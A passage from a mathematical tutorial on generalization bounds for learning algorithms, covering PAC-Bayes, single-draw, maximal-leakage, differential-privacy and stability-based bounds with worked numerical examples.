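q ≤ (β/(1 − e^(−β)))·p + (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(n(1 − e^(−β))).

*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) describes this as a rate of 1/n, and the KL term falls at that rate. But with β = 0.88 the first coefficient is 1.50, so at a training error of 0.02 the bound stays about 0.01 above the training error however large the sample is. A smaller β brings that coefficient towards 1 but multiplies the KL term by roughly 1/β. Balancing the two for a fixed positive training error requires β to shrink as 1/√n, so the rate returns to 1/√n.

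A related bound by Thiemann and colleagues has a parameter that the analyst may choose after seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors and all λ between 0 and 2,

q ≤ p/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

This λ is on a different scale from the one in earlier sections. It can be chosen safely because the inequality is a relaxation of Maurer's bound, which already includes the ln(2√n) term. Seldin explains how to minimise the limit by alternately updating the posterior and λ. For a fixed λ the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior described earlier, with λn in place of λ, and for a fixed posterior the best λ has a closed formula. No step raises the limit, but the procedure can stop short of the global minimum. In the running example the best λ is 0.63 and the limit is 0.054. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found another linear form that is as tight as the binary KL bound,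 which shows that the best posterior for Maurer's bound is also a Gibbs posterior, with a λ that depends on the data.

### The best comparison function

The squared difference, the binary KL and C_β are all convex functions Δ(p, q) that one can put through the standard route. Each gives

Δ(p, q) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) + ln E[e^(nΔ)])/n,

with the expectation taken for a fixed model at the least favourable true error. A larger Δ makes the left-hand side more demanding but also raises the expectation on the right. For coin flips, these effects nearly cancel beyond the binary KL. Suppose Δ exceeds kl by ε at some possible training error k/n and true error q. That training error has probability at least e^(−n·kl)/(n + 1), so the expectation is at least e^(nε)/(n + 1). The right-hand side therefore rises by at least ε − ln(n + 1)/n, which takes back almost all of the gain.

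In *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, Hellström and Guedj extend this idea beyond bounded losses. They assume that the exponential moments of each model's loss are no larger than those of a reference distribution with the same mean. Coin flips serve as references for losses between 0 and 1, and Gaussians with a fixed variance for sub-Gaussian losses. For a reference variable X with mean q, the Cramér function is

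Δ(p, q) = max over t of (tp − ln E[e^(tX)]).

This is the binary KL for coin flips, (p − q)²/(2σ²) for Gaussians, and q − p + p ln(p/q) for Poisson variables. In all three cases, it is the KL divergence between two reference distributions with means p and q.

For average bounds, Hellström and Guedj proved that no other comparison function allowed by their theorem gives a smaller limit. If the prior is the algorithm's average output distribution, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

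kl(average training loss ‖ average loss on new data) ≤ I(W;S)/n.

With a KL term of 100 nats and an average training error of 0.02, this bound limits the average true error to 0.0465. Maurer's bound gives 0.0479 when the observed training error and KL term have the same values, so requiring 95% confidence raises the bound by 0.14 percentage points. In the Gaussian case, Xu and Raginsky's inequality is the best average bound, so a tighter one would need a stronger assumption about the loss or a different kind of proof.

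Their result for high-probability bounds is weaker. The floor that Foong and colleagues found for bounded losses carries over, with the Cramér function in place of the binary KL, but again without a proof that it is a valid bound. A valid bound needs the extra term ln E[e^(nΔ)]. It is at most ln(2√n) for losses between 0 and 1, but infinite for Poisson and gamma references. For those cases Hellström and Guedj start from a bound with fixed t and take a union bound, which adds

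ln(π²/3) + 2 ln(1 + min(n × training loss, KL(P‖Q)))

nats instead. This version also applies to losses between 0 and 1. At zero training error it adds 1.2 nats, compared with 5.3 in Maurer's bound, but at a training error of 0.02 in the running example it adds 10.4. Casado and colleagues later showed that the extra term need never grow faster than ln n if n − 1 replaces n in the denominator.

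## Bound the one model that was actually drawn

The PAC-Bayes bounds in the last three sections limit only the gap averaged over the posterior. This average gives a weak bound for a hospital that draws one threshold and keeps it. If the posterior-average error on new patients is 4.8%, Markov's inequality guarantees only that, with probability at least 0.95 over the draw, the drawn threshold has an error of at most 96%.

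### Apply Markov's inequality before averaging

Changing the order of the steps in the proof gives a much better limit. The squared-gap derivation showed that every fixed model satisfies

E_S[exp((n − 1)·gap²/(2σ²))] ≤ √n.

The same inequality holds on average over the prior Q. Weighting each model by Q/P, as before, turns this into an average over the posterior P. With ι(W,S) = ln(P(W)/Q(W)) for the information density, the result is

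E[exp((n − 1)·gap(W,S)²/(2σ²) − ι(W,S))] ≤ √n,

where the expectation covers both the sample and the drawn model.

A PAC-Bayes proof would now average the exponent over the posterior. If we skip that step and apply Markov's inequality at once, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

|gap(W,S)| ≤ √((2σ²/(n − 1)) · (ι(W,S) + ln(√n/δ))).

This is the single-draw bound in the correction by Hellström and Durisi. The same change of order works for every PAC-Bayes bound that comes from an exponential inequality of this kind, as Hellström and colleagues point out. For the binary KL, it gives

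kl(training error of W ‖ true error of W) ≤ (ι(W,S) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The information density is often easier to compute than the KL term. It requires only the values of two densities at the drawn model, whereas the KL term is an integral that has a closed form for relatively few distributions.

The limit depends on which model the algorithm draws. Suppose the prior and the posterior over a network's weights are Gaussians of the same width with different centres, and the KL term is 100 nats. The information density is then normally distributed with mean 100 and variance 200, so about 95% of draws fall between 72 and 128 nats. If the drawn network misclassifies 2% of the 10,000 training examples, the limit on its true error ranges from 4.3% to 5.2% over those draws, which is within about half a percentage point of the corresponding PAC-Bayes limit of 4.8% on the average error.

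### One algorithm at a time

A single-draw bound covers only one algorithm, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors at once. The single-draw bound's probability includes the random draw of the model from the posterior, so changing the posterior changes that probability. If the bound held for all posteriors simultaneously, an analyst could draw a model and then declare that the posterior had been equal to the prior. The information density would then be zero for every model, however badly it had overfitted. The analyst must use the distribution from which the algorithm actually drew. Someone who trains 50 networks with different settings and keeps one needs to divide δ by 50, which adds 3.9 nats to the ln(1/δ) term.

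The requirements on the two distributions are also stricter. A PAC-Bayes bound requires the posterior to give zero probability to any set of models that has zero probability under the prior, a condition called absolute continuity. The correction by Hellström and Durisi adds the reverse condition to avoid measurability problems. A posterior restricted to thresholds with no training errors would violate the reverse condition if the prior covered all thresholds. For a finite list of models, the bound still holds without the reverse condition, because the excluded models drop out of a sum of positive terms.

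### Deterministic algorithms with continuous outputs

Suppose the hospital sets its threshold to the mean marker level of the ill patients in the sample. The posterior then puts all its probability on that one number. A prior with a density gives every number probability zero, so the ratio of posterior to prior at the output is infinite. Using the algorithm's average output distribution as the prior does not help if that distribution also has a density.

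No proof of this type can succeed, because every actual pair of sample and threshold lies on the graph of a function. If we draw the threshold independently of the sample, the pair lands on that graph with probability zero. An event can therefore have probability one under the real algorithm and zero under independence, so a small probability under independence doesn't bound the real probability. The KL term is also infinite, and PAC-Bayes bounds fail for the same reason.

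Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the information density is finite, but it is often still very large. With a uniform prior over the 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit threshold, it is 44 nats. For a million 32-bit network weights, it would be 22 million nats, while at n = 10,000 the squared-gap bound becomes vacuous at about 20,000 nats.

The usual remedy is to add noise to the computed model, but then the guarantee applies to the noisy model, which may be less accurate. Another option is a deterministic majority vote over the posterior. Whenever the vote misclassifies a patient, models holding at least half of the posterior's weight also misclassify that patient, so the vote's error is at most twice the posterior average. A PAC-Bayes limit of 4.8% becomes 9.6% for the vote. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives a general way to derive guarantees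 for a single classifier from PAC-Bayes bounds. Its limits were up to a factor of two smaller than those of popular alternatives, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

### Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes papers often call single-draw bounds "disintegrated". *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* traces them to 2007 work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret.

This 2026 paper uses such bounds to build a self-bounding algorithm, which returns a guarantee along with the model. Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general version in 2020, in which any positive function of model and sample can replace the exponential above. The binary KL form is a special case.

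Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replaced the information density with a divergence that does not depend on the drawn model. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

It tends to the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and never decreases as α grows. With α = 2, their theorem gives

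kl(training error of W ‖ true error of W) ≤ (D₂(P‖Q) + ln(2√n) + 3 ln(2/δ))/n.

At δ = 0.05, the confidence terms are 8.1 nats larger than in the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues. Replacing the KL term with D₂ can increase the bound more. For the two Gaussians above, D₂ is 200 nats, twice the KL term, and the limit at a training error of 2% rises to 6.4%.

Viallard and colleagues accept this looser formula because it is easier to minimise during training. The information density varies with each draw of the weights, which makes the training objective noisy, while the Rényi divergence is fixed for a given posterior. In their experiments with neural networks, minimising the Rényi bound was more stable and gave better final results.

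### Measures that are known beforehand

These limits are available only after the algorithm has run. To decide how many patients to recruit, a hospital needs a constant that holds for every sample. Mutual information is such a constant, but a bound that uses it alone contains a factor of 1/δ, which stricter measures of dependence avoid.

P(w|s) is the posterior probability of model w given sample s, and P_W(w) is its average over samples. Three common measures for a finite list of models follow.

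- The α-mutual information, for α > 1, is I_α = (α/(α − 1)) · ln Σ_w (E_S[P(w|S)^α])^(1/α). It is the smallest Rényi divergence of order α between the true joint distribution and one in which the model comes from a fixed prior.
- The maximal leakage is L = ln Σ_w max_s P(w|s), where the maximum runs over all samples that can occur.
- The max-information is I_max = max over s and w of ln(P(w|s)/P_W(w)), the largest possible information density when the prior is the average output distribution.

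If the leakage is L, then e^L is the largest factor, over all properties of the sample, by which seeing the model can raise someone's chance of guessing the property correctly.

We can compare the measures using the four thresholds from the first section. The algorithm favours either A or B, so the sum in the leakage formula is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6. An outsider guessing which threshold the sample favours is right half the time without seeing the model and 80% of the time after seeing it, which is 1.6 times as often.

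| Measure | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.253 |
| α-mutual information, α = 2 | 0.365 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.470 |
| Max-information | 0.560 |

Mutual information is at most the leakage L, which is at most the max-information. To see why, take the prior Q*(w) = max_s P(w|s)/e^L, which sums to one over all models. No information density relative to Q* exceeds L, and no other prior gives a smaller maximum. Max-information is the maximum density relative to the average output distribution, so it is at least L. Mutual information is the smallest average density over all priors, so it is at most the average relative to Q*, which cannot exceed L. The α-mutual information never decreases with α, and it goes from the mutual information at α = 1 to the leakage as α tends to infinity.

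### The Hölder argument

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2020), in *Robust Generalization via α-Mutual Information*, used Hölder's inequality to obtain a single-draw bound from these measures. For each model w, let B_w be the set of samples on which the absolute value of w's gap exceeds g. Since w is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of B_w by 2 exp(−ng²/(2σ²)).

1. Write r(s,w) = P(w|s)/P_W(w). If S and W are drawn independently, weighting each pair by r restores the true joint distribution. Hence P(|gap| > g) = E_W E_S[1{S in B_W} · r(S,W)], where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

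2. Hölder's inequality separates the two factors. For each w, the inner expectation is at most P(B_w)^((α−1)/α) · (E_S[r(S,w)^α])^(1/α).

3. Replace P(B_w) with its upper limit, which is the same for every model, and average the other factor over W. That average is exp(((α − 1)/α) · I_α), so

P(|gap| > g) ≤ exp(((α − 1)/α) · (I_α + ln 2 − ng²/(2σ²))).

4. Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for g. With probability at least 1 − δ,

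|gap| ≤ √((2σ²/n) · (I_α + ln 2 + (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1/δ))).

The dependence on 1/δ is logarithmic for every α above 1, but its coefficient grows without limit as α falls to 1. This is because step 2 raises the probability of B_w to the power (α − 1)/α, which tends to zero, so the result tends to 1 even when B_w is rare.

The table gives the limits for n = 10,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, assuming that I_α is 100 nats at the chosen α.

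| α | Coefficient of ln(1/δ) | Limit at δ = 0.05 | Limit at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.082 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1.001 | 1,001 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

A smaller α can still help, because I_α may fall by more than the confidence term rises. All the quantities are constants, so an analyst who knows I_α can choose the best α without a union bound.

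The bound has to break down at α = 1, because a logarithmic bound that still worked there would contradict the subset construction. For n = 10,000, the algorithm in that construction has a mutual information of at most 2.8 nats, but its α-mutual information at α = 2 and its leakage are both about 6,900 nats. The leakage bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.59, which is above the gap of 0.5 on bad samples.

### The leakage bound

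As α tends to infinity, the Hölder bound becomes

P(|gap| > g) ≤ 2 exp(L − ng²/(2σ²)), or |gap| ≤ √((2σ²/n) · (L + ln(2/δ))) with probability at least 1 − δ.

The prior Q* gives a shorter proof. For every sample, the posterior probability of any set of models is at most e^L times the set's probability under Q*. A model drawn from Q* is independent of the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its failure probability, and multiplying that by e^L gives the bound for the posterior. If a deterministic algorithm can output M different models, L is ln M, and the result is the union bound over those models.

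Hellström and Durisi derived a similar bound from the information density, but with 2 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). At δ = 0.05 the difference is 3.7 nats.

Leakage is also easier to know in advance than the other measures, because the only feature of the data distribution that affects it is which samples can occur. Suppose a computed threshold lies between 0 and 1, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. For continuous outputs, an integral of densities replaces the sum over models, and here it is at most 1 + 1/(0.01 × √(2π)) = 40.9. The leakage is therefore at most 3.7 nats, and the limit on the gap is 0.019. But the bound on leakage grows with the number of parameters. If each parameter lies between 0 and 1 and gets independent noise of this size, the bound reaches 100 nats with 27 parameters.

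Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, emphasise two further properties of leakage. Processing the model without going back to the data cannot increase it. The bounds on leakage also add up over successive analyses, even if each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. If the first analysis leaks at most 40 nats and the second leaks at most 60 given any result of the first, together they leak at most 100.

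### Differential privacy limits max-information

Differential privacy, introduced with the monitor technique, guarantees small max-information. Under its strict form, ε-differential privacy, replacing one example changes the probability of any model w by a factor of at most e^ε, with no additive allowance. Any sample can become any other in at most n replacements, so P(w|s) ≤ e^(nε) · P(w|s′) for all s and s′. Averaging over s′ gives P(w|s) ≤ e^(nε) · P_W(w), so the max-information is at most nε.

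This limit assumes that all n examples push the information density in the same direction. On most samples their effects partly cancel. To take advantage of this, we can ignore a small set of outcomes with probability β. The approximate max-information is the smallest k for which every event E satisfies

P(E) ≤ e^k · Q(E) + β,

where P is the true joint distribution of sample and model, and Q is the distribution in which the two are independent. If the information density exceeds k with probability at most β, this inequality holds.

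For a private algorithm, we can find such a k by fixing the model w and revealing the examples one at a time. Let R_i be the logarithm of the factor by which the ith example changes the probability of w, given the earlier examples. The information density is the sum of these n terms. By privacy, two possible values of the ith example give values of R_i that differ by at most ε, so R_i lies in an interval of length ε. Given w and the earlier examples, the mean of e^(−R_i) is 1, because this factor restores the original distribution of the ith example. Hoeffding's lemma, which also supplies the value σ = (b − a)/2 for bounded variables, then gives

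0 = ln E[e^(−R_i)] ≤ −E[R_i] + ε²/8.

Each term therefore has a mean of at most ε²/8. By Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for terms that may depend on earlier ones, the information density is at most

k = nε²/8 + ε√((n/2) · ln(1/β))

except with probability β.

*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) gives this formula as the simplest case of a more general theorem. The formula improves on a 2015 result by Dwork and colleagues, whose first term was nε²/2 and whose logarithm was ln(2/β). The order nε² was already known to be the best possible, so the new result improves the constant.

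For n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we can assign half of δ to β and the other half to the event that the gap is large.

| Bound on max-information | Nats | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| nε, with β = 0 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Dwork and colleagues, 2015 | 65 | 0.059 |
| Lampert and colleagues, 2026 | 26 | 0.039 |

As n grows with ε fixed, the bound on the gap tends to ε/4 (0.025 here) rather than zero, because the leading term grows in proportion to n. Lampert and colleagues therefore suggest that strengthening privacy is a more promising way to get a guarantee than adding data alone, although a larger sample makes it easier to add noise without ruining the model.

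The limit can go to zero as n grows when there are few possible training examples. Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, consider algorithms that ignore the order of the examples and have a discrete set of outputs. If there are m distinct possible examples and ε is between 1/n and 1, the leakage is at most (m − 1)(1 + ln(nε + 1)), which grows only logarithmically with n. A marker with two levels and a diagnosis with two values make m = 4, which gives 23.7 nats and a limit of 0.037 in the same setting. With m = 5, the limit at n = 10,000 is 0.042, which is worse than the max-information limit.

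### Approximate privacy

Many practical algorithms add Gaussian noise, which does not give ε-differential privacy for any ε. They satisfy only the weaker condition, which has a small additive allowance τ. Lampert and colleagues prove that the approximate max-information has no finite bound in general if β is below nτ. This is because the weaker condition allows an algorithm to publish each training example with probability τ, and so to reveal at least one with probability close to nτ. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.025, τ must be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If τ is 10⁻⁸, their bound is less than 0.02 nats above the value in the table.

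A recent change-of-measure inequality by Liu and colleagues fits this setting closely. For any γ ≥ 1,

P(E) ≤ γ · Q(E) + E_Q[max(r − γ, 0)],

where r is the ratio of P to Q. An older inequality has P(r > γ) as its last term. The older term counts how often the ratio exceeds γ, while the new one also takes account of how far it exceeds γ. In the four-threshold example, r is 1.75 whenever the algorithm outputs the favoured threshold. This has probability 0.7 under P and 0.4 under Q. At γ = 1.5, the older term is 0.7 and the new one is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

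Liu and colleagues show that the new term is at most β exactly when the approximate max-information is at most ln γ. Their bound for approximate privacy contains unspecified constants because it relies on a 2016 theorem that does not give them. Lampert and colleagues give explicit constants, which make it possible to calculate a limit.

Another of their inequalities uses the χ² divergence, which is E_Q[r²] − 1:

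P(E) ≤ Q(E) + √(Q(E)(1 − Q(E)) · χ²).

The square root roughly doubles the confidence term to 2 ln(1/δ), as in the Hölder bound with α = 2. The inequality therefore improves on the leakage bound only if ln χ² is smaller than the leakage by more than about ln(1/δ). Liu and colleagues give examples of this improvement with Gaussian and Laplace noise.

### Learning the prior from the same data

Max-information also makes it possible to use a prior that depends on the sample, which the standard PAC-Bayes proof does not allow. If a private algorithm learns the prior, Lampert and colleagues add the algorithm's approximate max-information at β = δ/2 to the KL term and replace ln(2√n/δ) with ln(4√n/δ). The resulting binary KL bound still holds for all posteriors at once.

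They tested this on MNIST with a network of 1.2 million parameters. The private algorithm was a form of stochastic gradient descent that limits the influence of each example and adds noise to every update. Its max-information was at most 1,224 nats, but the learned prior was so much closer to the final posterior that the total penalty fell from 0.136 to 0.025 nats per training example. The bound on the true error fell from 32.5% with a prior fixed in advance to 23.3% with the private prior, even though the training error rose from 10.4% to 14.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 13.2 million parameters, the private prior gave a bound of 75.7%, while the fixed prior gave a vacuous one.

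## Bound the KL term before seeing the data

A PAC-Bayes bound contains a KL term that depends on the observed sample, so a hospital cannot compute it while planning a study. An analyst may also want a prior that depends on the unknown data distribution, because such a prior can make the KL term much smaller. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) describes this term as typically the largest part of the bound. But the analyst cannot compute the term even after training, because the prior is unknown. In both situations, the analyst has to prove from what is known about the algorithm that the KL term is small on nearly every sample.

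### Divide δ between the gap and the KL term

Choose a constant K before seeing the sample. The guarantee can fail because the gap exceeds its PAC-Bayes limit or because the KL term exceeds K. If each event has probability at most δ/2, then by the union bound neither occurs with probability at least 1 − δ. Because K is a constant, the analyst can tune λ to it, and the fixed-λ bound gives

E_P[gap] ≤ √(2σ²(K + ln(2/δ))/n).

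An analyst who knows only the mean of the KL term can use Markov's inequality to set K = 2E[KL]/δ. The mean is smallest, at I(W;S), when the prior is the algorithm's average output distribution. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) notes that when the KL term is inside a concave function, such as a square root, this prior minimises only an upper limit on the average bound. In the running example, K is 4,000 nats and the limit on the gap is 0.45.

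An even split of δ makes the limit looser than necessary here, because the share assigned to the gap enters through a logarithm, while the mean KL term is divided by the other share. Assigning 0.001 to the gap and 0.049 to the KL term gives K = 2,041 and lowers the limit to 0.32, which matches the best of the earlier limits based on mutual information. No split removes the factor of 1/δ, as the subset construction showed.

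*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) uses Markov's inequality with a threshold K that grows with the sample size. If the mutual information is at most f(n), the KL term is at most √(n·f(n)), except with probability √(f(n)/n). For 100 nats of mutual information and 10,000 examples, the KL term is at most 1,000 nats, with a failure probability of 0.1. With a million examples and the same mutual information, the bound is 10,000 nats and the failure probability is 0.01. The bound on the KL term divided by n equals the failure probability, so both go to zero whenever f(n)/n does. (The printed lemma assumes that f(n) itself goes to zero, but the proof does not need that.) Low mutual information therefore implies a small KL term per example on most samples. The dependence on 1/δ is not logarithmic, since making the failure probability ten times smaller requires a hundred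 times as many examples at the same mutual information.

An algorithm can also enforce a limit on its own KL term. Moran and colleagues start from a weak learner that trains on a few examples, with an average error of at most ½ − a and a mean KL term of at most b relative to a prior that does not depend on the data distribution. Their algorithm runs the weak learner on many small subsamples and takes a majority vote. Whenever a run's KL term reaches 2b/a, the algorithm discards the run and draws a new subsample. With T = ⌈8 ln n/a²⌉ + 1 runs, the KL term of the vote is at most 2bT/a plus a small logarithm. This bound holds on every sample, so the analyst can assign all of δ to the gap.

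The method assumes that the class can fit the data without errors, in which case the vote makes no training errors. Its constants are large. For b = 1 nat, a weak error of 0.25 and n = 10,000, the KL term is at most about 9,450 nats, and the binary KL bound limits the true error to 0.61. For n = 10,000,000, the KL term is at most about 16,500 nats and the true error is at most 0.0017.

### Higher moments and tails

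An analyst who knows more than the mean can choose a smaller K. Hellström and Durisi apply Markov's inequality to the tth power of the KL term, which gives

K = (E[KLᵗ])^(1/t) / (δ/2)^(1/t).

Suppose the KL term has a mean of 100 nats and a standard deviation of 20. With t = 2, K is 645 nats and the limit on the gap is 0.18. Subtracting the mean before applying the inequality shows that the KL term exceeds 100 + 20/√0.025 = 226 nats with probability at most 0.025, which lowers the limit on the gap to 0.11.

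For a single-draw bound, the information density takes the place of the KL term, and its whole tail can enter the bound. Here P is again the true joint distribution of sample and model, and Q the one in which they are independent. The older change-of-measure inequality from the previous section, which information theorists call the strong converse lemma, states that for any event E and threshold γ,

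P(E) ≤ P(information density > γ) + e^γ · Q(E).

To prove this, split E according to whether the density exceeds γ. Where it does not, P is at most e^γ times Q. If E is the event that the gap exceeds ε in size, Hoeffding's inequality bounds Q(E). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound of Hellström and Durisi:

|gap| ≤ √((2σ²/n) · (γ + ln(2/(δ − P(information density ≥ γ))))) with probability at least 1 − δ.

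The threshold γ must be large enough for the tail probability to stay below δ, but a larger γ raises the limit. This proof does not use λ, so the error in the 2020 paper does not affect it.

The table applies the bound to the two Gaussians from the previous section. The KL term is 100 nats on every sample, and the information density is normal with mean 100 and variance 200. Each γ leaves a tail probability of at most δ/2. The first row repeats the earlier limit, which uses only mutual information.

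| Known about the information density | Limit at δ = 0.05 | Limit at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.32 | 71 |
| Mean and variance | 0.098 | 1.0 |
| Mean and 4th central moment | 0.087 | 0.20 |
| Mean and 8th central moment | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| Mean and 28th central moment | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| Full distribution | 0.081 | 0.096 |

Hellström and Durisi conclude that controlling higher moments weakens the dependence on δ. The best moment order t depends on δ. With t = 2 ln(2/δ), which is 29 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor (δ/2)^(−1/t) is only √e, or 1.65. If the moments grow slowly with t, as they do for a Gaussian, the bound then depends on δ only logarithmically. Choosing t requires no union bound, as with α in the Hölder bound. Letting t go to infinity replaces the moment with the largest possible deviation from the mean, which is infinite for a Gaussian.

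Aminian, Toni and Rodrigues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Moments of the Generalization Error of Learning Algorithms*, choose the order in the same way but work with moments of the gap. One of their limits is

|gap| ≤ 2.38 · √((2σ²/n) · (ln(χ² + 1) + 2 ln(1/δ))),

where χ² is the χ² divergence between P and Q. Aminian and colleagues describe their χ² bound as typically tighter than the leakage bound, but the constant of 2.38 makes this doubtful. If ln(χ² + 1) is 100 nats, the limit at δ = 0.05 is 0.17, compared with 0.073 from the Hölder argument with α = 2.

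### Stable algorithms with Gaussian noise

Moments and tails of the KL term are rarely known, so they have to follow from some property of the algorithm that an analyst can check. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, use stability. Suppose the algorithm computes a vector of weights A(S) and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each weight. The posterior is a Gaussian centred at A(S). For the prior, take a Gaussian of the same width centred at the average output E[A(S)]. Then

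KL(P‖Q) = ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖²/(2τ²).

The centre of the prior is unknown, but the analyst only needs to show that the output A(S) is usually close to it. Let the sensitivity c be the largest distance that A(S) can move when one training example changes.

1. Bound the average distance. Reveal the examples one at a time and follow the conditional expectation of A(S). Each example moves it by at most c, and the moves are uncorrelated, so their mean squared lengths add up to at most nc². The average distance from A(S) to E[A(S)] is therefore at most c√n.

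2. Bound the deviation from the average. Replacing one example changes the distance by at most c. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, shows that the distance exceeds its mean by more than c√((n/2) ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ/2.

3. Add the two limits, square the sum and divide by 2τ². Except with probability δ/2,

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (nc²/(2τ²)) · (1 + √(½ ln(2/δ)))².

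With a sensitivity of 0.002, 10,000 examples, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the average distance is at most 0.2 and the deviation is at most 0.272. The KL term is therefore at most 0.472²/0.02 = 11.1 nats, and the gap is at most 0.027. If the posterior misclassifies 2% of the training patients on average, the binary KL bound limits its true error to 3.0%. The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard bound on the variance of a function of independent variables, would halve the nc² in step 1 and lower the KL limit to 8.5 nats.

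Step 1 also shows that the mean KL term is at most 2 nats, so I(W;S) is at most 2 nats. The next table compares the bounds we get from this mean with those we get from concentration.

| δ | KL term, by concentration | Limit on the gap, by concentration | Limit on the gap, from I(W;S) ≤ 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 27.3 | 0.046 | 10 |

The concentration limits apply to the posterior average and the others to a single drawn model.

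Rivasplata and colleagues apply the result to support vector machines, linear classifiers that minimise a training loss plus ρ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the sensitivity is at most 2/(ρn), so the numbers above correspond to ρ = 0.1. The limit on the KL term does not depend on the number of weights. The effect of the noise on a prediction does not depend on it either, because the noise shifts a patient's score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation at most τ. With τ = 0.1, a patient whose score is 0.2 on the correct side of the boundary has at most a 2.3% chance of being misclassified in each draw.

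The usual prior for such classifiers is centred at zero, which makes the KL term ‖A(S)‖²/(2τ²). The analyst can compute this from the sample, so no second event is needed. For a weight vector of length 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL term is 50 nats, and the prior at the average output gives a smaller bound for any vector longer than 0.47. The prior at zero has an advantage when the analyst tunes τ. Scaling the weights and the noise together changes no classification, so one fixed prior covers every value of τ. With the prior at the average output, different values of τ require different priors, so Rivasplata and colleagues use a union bound that assigns δ/(k(k + 1)) to the kth value they try.

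They tested both bounds on five data sets and reported results for the two most extreme. Two older stability bounds were vacuous for almost all settings. On the smaller set, with 768 examples, the new bound was tighter than the one with the prior at zero for nearly all strongly regularised classifiers. On the larger set, with 7,200 examples, it was tighter over a narrower range, although using it to select settings seemed to give a much lower test error.

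The factor nc² assumes the worst data distribution. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, replaces it with the actual variance V = E‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖², which may be much smaller, under the condition that 12nc² ≤ τ². The example above fails this condition, which would require τ to be at least 0.69. Where the condition does hold, V is at most τ²/12, so the term that contains it, 6V/τ², is at most half a nat. Knowing the variance can then save very little. A more useful feature of the theorem is that it also covers a single drawn model, with no logarithm of n:

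gap ≤ √((3V/τ² + ln(1/δ))/n).

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 0.018.

### Gibbs posteriors

Let P be the Gibbs posterior with weights proportional to Q₀(w)·e^(−β × training loss), where Q₀ is a fixed base distribution. Catoni proposed comparing P with the prior Q*, which replaces the training loss in this formula with the loss on new data. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor later showed how to bound KL(P‖Q*).

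The log-ratio of P to Q* at a model w is β times the gap of w, plus a constant that depends only on the sample. The constant cancels when we add the divergences in the two directions:

KL(P‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖P) = β(E_P[gap] − E_Q*[gap]).

*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) uses this symmetrised divergence to tighten the bound of Lever and colleagues. The identity limits the KL term in terms of the gap, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap in terms of the KL term, so together they limit both quantities.

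Let K be KL(P‖Q*), let a = ln(√n/δ), and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. The squared-gap bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it covers P and also Q* itself, whose KL term is zero. Dropping KL(Q*‖P) from the identity gives

K ≤ (β/√(2(n − 1))) · (√(K + a) + √a).

Since K is the product of √(K + a) − √a and √(K + a) + √a, dividing by the latter leaves √(K + a) ≤ √a + β/√(2(n − 1)). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

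KL(P‖Q*) ≤ β²/(2(n − 1)) + β√(2a/(n − 1)) and E_P[gap] ≤ β/(2(n − 1)) + √(a/(2(n − 1))).

The analyst does not have to split δ here, because one event controls both the gap and the KL term. The analyst can also substitute the limit on the KL term into the binary KL bound, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes.

Maurer obtained a single-draw bound by a different route. Changing one example alters the log-weight of a model by at most β/n and the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most the same amount. The log-density of each model therefore changes by at most 2β/n, so it stays close to its average over samples. This average plays the role of the prior's log-density. It defines a distribution with total mass at most 1, by Jensen's inequality, and the usual exponential-moment argument then gives

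gap ≤ β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The table shows both limits for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

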